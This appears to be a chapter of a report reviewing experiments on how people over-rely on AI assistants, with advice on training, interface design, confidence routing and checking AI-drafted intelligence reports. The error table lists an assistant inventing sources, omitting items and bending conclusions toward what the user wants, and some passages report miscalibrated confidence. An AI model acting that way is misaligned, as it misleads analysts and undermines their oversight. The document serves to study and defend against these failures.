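Experiments in other fields suggest that knowing the subject gives some protection against wrong AI advice, even without training in AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and paid online participants made decisions about teaching. When they saw only an AI's wrong verdict, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the online participants 75.5 percent. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that professional training had a much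 stronger effect among radiology residents, but it included only 20 of them.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, at 82 and 46 percent, but still made many mistakes. These drops may exaggerate the harm compared with having no advice, because correct suggestions could have raised the higher figures.

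Another problem is that the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task had not changed, which is true, but people's expectations of AI may have changed. On balance, cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. The cadets may have got this view from West Point or from three years of chatbot mistakes. Neither beliefs about AI nor background in it significantly predicted who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that knowledge of AI explains the difference between the two groups.

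Cadets did pay more attention than the public to the adviser's label. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. For the public, the figures were 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Relying on the label is a good habit where testing predicts accuracy, as it should in a well-run agency, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to accuracy. People with this habit would be especially easy to mislead if an agency certified a poor tool.

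The results on rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 percent of the public's, and conclude that the groups hardly differ. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their totals don't fit that description. Each person did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, so the 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed with their first answer. The reported total is 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, and the reported total is 1,592.

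The totals therefore seem to include people who already agreed with the AI. If so, a cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept her answer counts as having rejected good advice. The AI was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' rounds, and the paper records 229 cases of aversion. At their practice accuracy, cadets would have started with a wrong answer in only about 60 of those rounds. Even if time pressure doubled their errors, the cadet would have been right from the start in nearly half of the 229 cases. So the 45 percent figures cannot show how often either group rejected good advice, or whether the cadets did so less often.

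*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) uses a sounder measure, which counts only cases where the physician and the AI disagreed. Physicians adopted the AI's answer 64 percent of the time when they had started wrong and the AI was right, and about 35 percent of the time when they had started right and the AI was wrong.

The aircraft experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because the cadets always looked at the aircraft and answered before receiving any advice. An imagery analyst whose software chooses which pictures she sees may never see the ones it leaves out, and the cadets' results do not show how she would perform.

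### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

People can learn how far to rely on an assistant if they find out when it is wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received advice from a language model and then learned the right answer. Within a few questions, they adjusted their reliance to match the model's accuracy. The paper notes that such quick feedback may be rare in ordinary use, and intelligence analysts get less of it than people in most jobs.

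The kind of mistake might also matter. Language models can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard, so an analyst who catches an assistant miscounting the ships in a notice may wonder what else it gets wrong. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether failures on easy tasks reduce reliance more than failures on hard ones. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams. The AI failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

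The more errors people had seen, the less they bid, but they lowered their bids by less than the AI's record warranted. A risk-neutral person who took the AI's success rate at face value would have bid that rate multiplied by 50 cents.

| Errors in ten attempts | Value of a new attempt at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

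The value of an attempt fell by 20 cents from the best record to the worst, while bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write the instructions for the AI themselves, so doubts about their own ability may have lowered all the bids and somewhat reduced the difference between them.

The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI bid less after seeing five errors on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones.

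Anthis and colleagues measured people's willingness to use the AI, which is different from willingness to accept a wrong answer. Their main comparison also averages bids over new diagrams of varying difficulty, so it can't show whether people learned to use the AI for one kind of diagram and avoid it for another, as calibrated trust would require.

### Teaching people about AI

Many proposals for analysts rely on AI-literacy training, which teaches people how AI systems work and where they fail. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, argues that analysts need to be able to ask three sets of questions about an AI tool, but do not need to learn how to build or operate it. The first is what problems the tool can address and whether they are relevant to what the decision-maker needs to know. The second is whether its training data was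 similar enough to the data in the present case. The third is what its output represents (for example, a description, a prediction or a cause) and what could make it unreliable.

For the missile question, the second set might lead an analyst to ask whether a launch detector was trained only on pictures of desert ranges. The curriculum is sensible and concentrates on reasoning that analysts already use on other sources. But Ellison, like the professor at the National Intelligence University, recommends the training without testing it.

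Briefly explaining how an AI assistant works can backfire by making people reject more of its correct advice. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students eight mathematics puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. Beforehand, a randomly chosen group read for about four minutes about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it. These students accepted 48.7 percent of the wrong recommendations, compared with 55.9 percent in the control group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also rejected 36.8 percent of the right recommendations, compared with 19.1 percent in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

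On average, each student who read the full text avoided about 0.3 wrong answers from ChatGPT and turned down about 0.7 right ones. The experiment penalised rejection unusually heavily, because students who turned down a recommendation could no longer choose that answer. The sample was also very small. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier studies in which short texts did reduce over-reliance. One text warned specifically that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data, which may have helped more than a general caution because it told people when to be careful.

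A health experiment in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points to a similar problem with general cautions. Warnings about risk lowered people's trust in medical advice from language models without making them more confident about when to rely on it. People who already knew more about AI did gain confidence, so warnings may work better alongside training than in place of it.

Practice looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop in which they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, evaluated the answer and revised the prompt. Two days later, the pupils used a language model on science problems not covered in the workshop. They accepted 51.5 percent of the poorly specified prompts the researchers suggested, while pupils who had not attended accepted 66.7 percent.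 After accepting such a prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 27.9 percent for the pupils who had not attended. They also judged the model's answers more accurately and got modestly higher scores.

Clerc and colleagues had to assign whole classes according to the school timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The analysis covered only 116 pupils and left out 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test. The researchers did not check whether the habits lasted. Questionnaires about AI did not reliably predict how pupils behaved, which suggests that an agency should judge a course by what analysts do afterwards rather than by how confident they feel.

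Koyuturk and colleagues tried a narrower kind of training in their survival experiment. All participants watched a video about AI, including its tendency to agree with users. Some then learned to keep their own assumptions out of prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence. After this training, the assistant was less likely to put people's wrong items in the exact positions people had given them. But it repeated just as many of those items, and people's final rankings were no more accurate.

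Longer courses don't fully protect people from wrong AI advice either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training diagnosed six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 percent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians given recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those given error-free ones, after statistical adjustment. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

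People may not notice when advice has made their judgement worse. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* describes 185 medical students who had not yet started clinical placements. With AI, 65 became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than other students did, so they seem to have noticed that it changed their minds but not whether the change was an improvement. An analyst's own account is therefore weak evidence of how well she handles an assistant.

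The best-supported training is practice with immediate feedback, although the evidence comes from online participants, schoolchildren and the quiz players described earlier. General explanations and warnings have had mixed results, and the courses proposed for intelligence analysts have not been tested on analysts. Expertise in the subject also helps, so an agency with a limited budget should be reluctant to cut courses on missiles or languages to pay for AI courses.

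A manager could combine these approaches by giving analysts past cases from their own field. For the missile question, an analyst might work through twenty earlier episodes at various ranges, only some of which ended in a test. She would write down her view, read the assistant's assessment, which would sometimes be wrong, make a final decision and then learn what happened. The cases should include plenty of good advice, or she may learn to reject all advice. She would also need to repeat the exercise after a major update to the assistant, because the new version may fail on different cases.

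## Choosing what the screen shows so that trust matches accuracy

Besides training the analyst, a manager can change what the assistant shows her. Suppose the assistant has searched for material on the missile question and found a notice closing the sea near the range. The screen could show her only the notice, or it could add an argument that a test is coming, a verdict, and a figure of 80 percent. Each addition saves her some work but also gives her a reason to skip some checking.

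### What an interface can show

| Element | How it could help | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | The analyst sees what the assistant looked for and what it found | A long list takes time to read and omits whatever the search missed |
| Quoted evidence | She can compare a claim with the source's own words | An accurate quotation can leave out the sentence that reverses its meaning |
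| Reasoning | She can look for the step that went wrong | A fluent argument can make a weak case look strong, and she may read it instead of the sources |
| Verdict | She gets an answer at once, which is useful if the assistant is usually right | She may adopt it when it is wrong |
| Confidence | She learns which answers most need checking | A high figure on a wrong answer discourages checking |
| Opposing arguments | She sees the case against the obvious answer | She has twice as much to read, and a feeble case may look equal to a good one |

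An evidence-only display shows search results and quotations but no reasoning, verdict or confidence. Analysts have to do more work with it than with a verdict, so its benefits need to justify the extra time.

### Routing by confidence at Google DeepMind

The most thorough comparison of these elements is *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In the study, people judged whether single sentences were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the majority label counted as the truth.

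The assistant was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training in fact-checking. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. To measure its confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, leaving about 33 per sentence. The most common verdict became the assistant's answer, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the confidence score.

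The assistant was right on 87.7 percent of the sentences. The 475 paid online participants were right 75.1 percent of the time individually, and 80.6 percent when the researchers took a majority vote among the people who had judged each sentence. But on the 280 sentences where the confidence score was 62 percent or lower, the assistant scored 60.5 percent and the people's majority vote 71.3 percent. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the assistant's verdict above that threshold and used the people's verdict below it. If *s* is the share of cases that go to people, *h* is people's accuracy on those cases and *a* is the assistant's, routing changes overall accuracy by

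*s*(*h* − *a*) = (280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 points.

That raises overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent, or about 30 more correct sentences. Routing worked because people's accuracy fell less than the assistant's on the hard sentences. With a higher threshold, people also receive sentences that the assistant handles better, and in this study routing's advantage over the assistant alone disappeared at a threshold of about 74 percent.

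An agency should probably expect a smaller gain. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it. The 71.3 percent also came from a vote among several people, while most agencies would send a hard case to one analyst. In the study's next round, individuals working unaided averaged 67.3 percent on these sentences, and at that rate routing would add only about one point.

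*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with visual puzzles in which a similar rule would have improved accuracy. The AI was right on 60 percent of the puzzles, and people who saw its probabilities for each answer scored 60.5 percent. If the AI had settled every puzzle on which its top answer was well ahead of its second, and people had settled the rest, the score would have been 69.5 percent. The researchers calculated this afterwards from existing answers and did not test the rule on a new group.

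### Ten displays for the hardest sentences

It isn't obvious what help to give people with the hard cases sent to them, because the assistant does worse than they do on those cases. Jain and colleagues recruited ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the assistant's output. The display of opposing arguments, for example, showed one full output arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. The main results for the 280 hard sentences were as follows.

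| Display | All hard sentences | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Opposing arguments | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
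| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (calculated from the other figures) |
| Everything, including confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |

A figure caption in the paper also gives 69.3 percent for the unaided group, but only 67.3 percent fits the breakdown in the last two columns.

The evidence-only display was the only one that clearly improved overall accuracy. It helped people when the assistant's verdict was right and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. The assistant can reach a wrong verdict from good sources. For example, it may find the correct shipping notice but misread the date, and someone who sees only the notice can still read the date correctly.

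The fuller displays helped more when the assistant was right, but its errors cancelled most of that gain. The assistant was right on about 60 out of 100 hard sentences. When the display showed its quotations, reasoning and verdict, people gave about nine more correct answers on those 60 and six or seven fewer on the other 40, even though every display carried warnings that the information might be misleading. Showing the verdict caused a statistically clear loss when confidence or reasoning appeared beside it, but not when it appeared alone.

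If these rates held for other sentences, showing reasoning and a verdict would beat showing evidence alone once the assistant was right more than about 74 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays outperformed evidence alone at higher confidence, but the assistant working alone did better still. It was right about 92 percent of the time on sentences above the routing threshold, and people using it never matched that. So the cases where a verdict helps people most are largely those the assistant could handle better without them.

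Opposing arguments did badly. The researchers had not trained the assistant to argue both sides, and this display contained twice as much text as the next longest, which may explain the result. People may have ignored it, since their accuracy barely depended on it. Search results without selected quotations were no better, and took people longer to work through than any other display.

The improvement from evidence is fairly large but less certain than it looks. Even if none of the nine displays had any effect, there would be up to about a one in five chance that at least one would differ this much from the unaided group. The gap was also smaller when the researchers offered to double people's pay for reaching 80 percent accuracy. On the hard sentences, the unaided group then scored 68.9 percent and the evidence group 72.4 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The bonus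 did not make people any less likely to follow wrong verdicts.

### What changed with practice

Jain and colleagues then combined routing with the evidence-only display. A majority vote of people who saw the evidence was right on 84.5 percent of the hard sentences, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent when those sentences went to unaided people. Some of the two-point gain may have come from practice, because the unaided votes came from the first round and people from earlier rounds could take part again in this one.

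A later wave of experiments supports that suspicion. By then the participants had done more fact-checking, for this study and for other teams. Individuals working unaided scored 74.1 percent on the hard sentences. The evidence-only display no longer made a clear difference, and the fullest display lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent. Routing still beat the assistant alone. It reached 90.3 percent accuracy with unaided majority votes and 90.5 percent when the voters saw evidence.

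This is the most important result for anyone buying a tool for experienced analysts. A display that helps newcomers may waste the time of people who know the work, and one that includes a verdict may make them worse at it. However, the practised participants were paid online workers, not professionals, and the researchers had screened them for general competence rather than skill at fact-checking. They judged isolated sentences, most of which a web search could settle, using one assistant built on a model that newer ones have since overtaken. A better assistant might leave fewer hard cases, and people might no longer outperform it on the rest.

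### Evidence that people will open

Quotations help only if people read them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 online participants difficult factual questions with answers from a language model. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
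|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, which is why so many participants agreed with the wrong answers. Sources made people agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones, while explanations made them agree more with both. Adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

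Yet people clicked a link only about a quarter of the time, so part of the effect must have come from just seeing that links were there. Several participants said that sources made an answer more credible or that missing sources were a warning sign. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but an assistant that attached irrelevant links to every answer might seem just as credible.

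Putting the documents in the same window makes people much more likely to read them. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants received an AI verdict, a certainty score and two documents for each of eight claims. They could open a document with one click, without leaving the page. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Written explanations reduced this reading. Of the people who had no explanation, 83 percent opened everything, compared with 55 or 57 percent of those who had one.

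Warren and colleagues left out the names of the sources so that people's existing opinions of them would not affect the results. Participants still tried to guess how reliable each document was, and some trusted documents because they contained statistics. An analyst who did the same would risk being misled by foreign propaganda, which often includes precise numbers. An evidence-only display for analysts needs to show who produced each document, when, and where they got their information. It should also group newspaper stories that rely on the same official.

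Analysts in finance and security often need to check a calculation, and a link to a dataset does not help much with that. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that reports that 31.3 percent of a shop's users abandon their purchases. Of all the visitors studied, 67.3 percent put something in a basket and 36 percent reached the checkout, and the chatbot subtracted the second figure from the first. The result is a share of all these visitors, but a reader could easily take it as a share of those with a basket, which would be about 47 percent. Law and colleagues built a display that shows these steps when the reader points at the number.

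Two experiments, each with 90 online participants, tested the display. Compared with no explanation, it made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. For incorrect claims, it also worked better than showing the program code, which is unsurprising because most readers can't follow code. The participants only rated how accurate the claims seemed and made no decisions with them, so the benefit to a working analyst is untested. Still, an assistant can hardly offer evidence that is easier to check than a calculation she can follow in ten seconds.

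### Explanations that persuade

Explanations help least when the reader can't test them. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 online participants to predict whether students had passed a course or whether people earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation that the researchers had asked the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations led people to follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, but did not improve accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive versions may also have slowed people down and made it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones.

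Length alone can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had participants read a model's explanations and estimate the probability that its answers were right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models tested are now old, but today's assistants still write at length unless someone tells them to be brief.

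Cohen and colleagues found the same problem and an exception to it. In their first experiment, 27 people tried to infer the missing pattern in visual puzzles. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent, when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation.

The exception came when 80 people answered verbal logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI was right on 60 percent of the questions. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5 percent, those who also saw its probabilities scored 47.0 percent, and those who saw its written explanation scored 72.5 percent. Readers of the explanation agreed with 89 percent of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5 percent of its wrong ones, the best result on both counts. The advantage was large, but the exact figures are uncertain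 because each group had 20 people.

A likely reason for the difference is that a verbal logic question contains everything needed to check an argument about it. The reader can compare each step with the passage, which is harder to do with a paragraph about rotating shapes or a claim about how students usually behave. On the missile question, an analyst can easily check the explanation that "the notice covers the same area as the one before the last test" if both notices are on the screen. But she has to judge the explanation that "the leadership probably wants to signal resolve" by how plausible it sounds.

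Contradictions can also help people spot wrong answers, if they notice them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves. One such answer said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. A designer could use software to find and highlight such contradictions instead of asking the model to remove them.

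Giving details on request worked best in the one comparison that included working analysts. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four displays on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students, who sorted simulated alerts with help from an AI. Accuracy was 65 percent with a confidence bar alone, 71 percent with a short written rationale, 78 percent with a panel showing what would have changed the AI's recommendation, and 82 percent with a confidence bar and a rationale that people could open if they wanted it. Some novices accepted written rationales uncritically.

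These results are encouraging but limited. Each person judged only four alerts with each display, and nobody worked without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether any display was better than having no assistant. Its "trust calibration" score came from a questionnaire on which a higher score means more trust, not a closer match between trust and accuracy. Another limitation is that Rajhans works for a company that sells security software.

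### Confidence in numbers and in words

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers marked 80 percent are right about 80 percent of the time. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, participants used the AI's verdict 63 percent of the time when its certainty was high and 47 percent when it was low. Relying more on the high-certainty verdicts did not help them, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that high certainty was no more common among right verdicts than wrong ones. Gor and colleagues, by contrast, found that the confidence AI teammates displayed only weakly predicted whether quiz teams changed their answers, and that its effect depended on the quality of the explanation.

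People can correct for a badly calibrated assistant if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) told 200 online participants that an AI had counted dots of two colours, showed them its confidence, and asked whether the AI was right. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the confidence score was the only useful clue. After each of 50 rounds, participants learned whether they had judged correctly.

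| How the scores behaved | Accuracy in the first 10 rounds | Accuracy in the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that low scores meant right answers | 42% | 69% |

With the reversed scale, 44 percent of participants never really learned the pattern. Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple equation,

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c* / (1 − *c*)),

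where *c* is the confidence the AI reports and *v* is the chance of being right that the person assigns to it. The number *b* measures general trust in the AI and *w* measures how strongly the person responds to the score. After every round, the person adjusts both according to the size of the surprise. At the start the averages were about 0.60 for *b* and 0.69 for *w*. A typical newcomer therefore treated a score of 50 percent as if it meant 65 percent, and a score of 10 percent as if it meant 29 percent. New users, in other words, gave low scores too little weight as warnings.

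Intelligence analysts rarely get such quick feedback, so their agency has to calibrate the scores before they see them.

Even a calibrated figure may not improve decisions by itself. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier research in which showing confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Its own experiment had more success after adjusting calibrated scores with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people distort probabilities. An intelligence service should be careful with this method, because the adjusted figure is meant to make people act sensibly and is not the true probability, and an analyst might copy it into her report.

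Many assistants express confidence in words, which works worse if nobody controls the wording. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" often don't match a model's internal confidence, which is the probability it computes for its answer. Models also hedge too little, according to research reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). In one test it describes, models' stated confidence averaged 94 percent regardless of how good their explanations were.

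Designers can make an assistant's wording reflect the model's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training models to use particular phrases for particular ranges of confidence, based on how people interpret 35 common expressions. US intelligence agencies have an official scale for words such as "likely", and an assistant that used those words differently would confuse analysts.

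The screen also has to make clear what a percentage refers to. "Test likely, 80 percent" might mean that the test has an 80 percent chance of happening, or that the assistant's answers of this kind are right 80 percent of the time. The standard for analytic writing separates probability from confidence to prevent this kind of confusion.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

In security work, even a perfectly calibrated probability is not enough to decide what to do with an alert, because the decision also depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose an alert has a 20 percent chance of being an attack, and missing an attack costs ten times as much as investigating a false alarm. The analyst should escalate the alert even though it is probably harmless, because closing it has an expected cost of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while escalating it has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

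Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose building this calculation into the display. Write *p* for the probability of an attack. Closing the alert costs *p* × *C*_miss on average, and escalating it costs (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

*p* ≥ *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss).

If a missed attack and a wasted investigation are equally harmful, the threshold for escalating an alert is a 50 percent probability of attack. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9 percent, because at that probability there are ten wasted investigations for each attack caught, and their combined harm equals that of missing the attack. The proposed screen shows the calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation to escalate or close.

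Chowdhury and Tanvir tried three rules on a public set of network records, using two simple detection models. The results for one, logistic regression, were as follows.

| Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate at 50 percent | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Escalate at 70 percent | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Escalate at 9 percent, after calibration | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

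With the other model, a random forest, the lowest threshold reduced missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 but raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007.

These results come from a simulation with no human participants. It assumed that analysts who see a raw confidence score close every alert below 70 percent, and that analysts who see the new display always follow its recommendation. The paper proposes a trial with 40 students and practitioners as future work. The simulation does show that a low threshold reduces total losses when each miss causes a large loss, but this follows almost directly from the formula. It is harder to determine whether real analysts would escalate an alert marked "9 percent" at the end of a long shift.

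The uncertainty label also had no effect on these results. The proposal's safety rule escalates any alert with a probability between 45 and 55 percent, but the 9 percent threshold already escalates them. The rule could matter only if misses were about as harmful as false alarms, or less harmful.

A security centre that wants to use the formula should calibrate its scores on its own alerts. A model calibrated on data full of attacks will produce probabilities that are far too high where real attacks are rare, and analysts will get more escalations than they can handle. Managers also have to put a number on the harm from a missed attack, which they may never have done explicitly. That number will differ between a test laptop and the server that holds everyone's passwords, so one threshold for the whole network is probably wrong.

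Intelligence analysts should use cost-weighting more narrowly. It makes sense for deciding which satellite images to look at first, because missing a launcher is worse than opening an image that shows nothing important. It should not change the probability in the finished judgement. If the analyst thinks a missile test has a 20 percent chance, she should write that and let the minister decide whether 20 percent is enough to act on.

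### A design sequence

The studies support starting with very little on the screen and adding an element only when a test with the agency's own analysts shows that it helps. A manager could make the choices in this order.

| Choice | Reasonable start | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to route cases | Score people and the assistant separately at each level of confidence, and send people only the cases on which they do better | People are no more accurate than the assistant on the cases they receive, or spot checks of the other cases find more errors than the scores predict |
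| Where to set the threshold | Use the costs of a miss and a false alarm, then test it on new cases | The queue grows faster than people can clear it, or serious misses fall just below the line |
| What to show on hard cases | Named and dated sources with quotations, in the same window and without a verdict | People leave the documents closed, or take longer than unaided colleagues without being more accurate |
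| Whether to add reasoning | Only steps that the analyst can check against something on the screen | People open fewer documents, or agree more often with wrong answers |
| Whether to add confidence | Only calibrated scores, with a label saying what the number means | Answers marked 80 percent are right much more or less than 80 percent of the time |
| Whether to add a verdict | Hold it back until the analyst has recorded her own view | Accuracy falls below the unaided level on cases where the assistant is wrong |

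The order matters because routing changes which cases people see, and the best display depends on the cases. If the agency tests displays on all its cases and then introduces routing, it may keep showing a verdict that looked helpful only because the test included the easy cases. The manager should repeat the comparison with an unaided group every few months, since Jain and colleagues found that practice alone could make a harmless display harmful.

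Routing is of little use for the missile question because there are too few past cases to calibrate the assistant's score. The analyst's screen could show the sea closure notice beside those from earlier tests and exercises, with the dates and areas lined up and the original text one click away. The assistant could also list, in two or three lines, the places it searched without finding anything, because nothing else on the screen could show her what information is missing.

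## Checking the assistant's work and finding its errors

An analyst can check an AI-assisted draft against its sources, her own knowledge or a second opinion. Each method finds some kinds of error and misses others, so it helps to know which errors to expect.

### Six kinds of error

Suppose the assistant has drafted a long background report on the neighbour's missile programme. It could go wrong in these ways.

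| Error | Example | Can a reader see it in the text? | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | The draft cites a shipping notice that nobody issued | No, it looks like any other citation | Try to open the source |
| Real source misread | The notice closes the sea on the 14th, but the draft has the 4th | Only if another passage gives the right date | Compare the claim with the source's wording |
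| Omission | The draft leaves out a later notice that cancelled the closure | Rarely | List what the report should contain, then look for each item |
| Wrong weighting | Three newspaper stories that rely on one official count as three sources | Sometimes, if the draft describes its evidence | Trace each item to its origin |
| Conclusion bent towards the user's wishes | The analyst asked for evidence of a test, and the draft calls a test likely | Sometimes, if the conclusion outruns the evidence | Ask again with neutral and opposite wording |
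| Planted falsehood | The neighbour published a fake exercise schedule, and the draft repeats it accurately | Rarely | Find a source the neighbour does not control |

A reviewer can find contradictions, bad arithmetic and unsourced claims by reading the draft alone. She has to open the cited documents to find most of the assistant's inventions and misreadings. But if someone has planted a falsehood in a cited document, opening it can make the falsehood more convincing, because the draft matches the source.

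Some of the best counts of such errors come from medicine, where AI "scribes" draft doctors' notes from consultations. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 565 notes from three commercial scribes. About 31 percent of the notes had at least one confirmed failure, and two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In three earlier audits by other researchers, omissions made up between 54 and 86 percent of all errors. An intelligence assistant may condense hundreds of documents rather than one conversation, so it has more to leave out.

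Misreadings can be small enough to look right. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an AI verifier had accepted and found five wrong, though none was invented. Two gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute instead of the guideline's 170, an error even a cardiologist might miss without the guideline open.

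### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose the report contains 1,000 statements, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong statements and also flags 5 percent of the correct ones. She finds 12 errors, misses 8 and raises 49 false alarms. Only about one in five of her 61 flags is a real error, and someone has to check all 61 to find out which.

A second reviewer who also misses 40 percent of errors and works independently will catch about five of the eight errors the first reviewer missed. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the errors.

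| Who reviews | Errors found | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 12 | 8 | 49 |
| Two independent reviewers, following up every flag | 17 | 3 | 96 |
| Two reviewers who rely on the same assistant | 14 | 6 | 49 to 96 |
| Two independent reviewers, following up only shared flags | 7 | 13 | 2 |

For the pair who rely on the same assistant, the table assumes that the assistant wrongly says that six of the 20 errors are correct and that both reviewers believe it. Each reviewer still catches 12 errors working alone, but neither can catch those six, so the second reviewer finds only about two more errors instead of five. A manager who sees two signatures on the review may not realise how little the second reviewer contributed.

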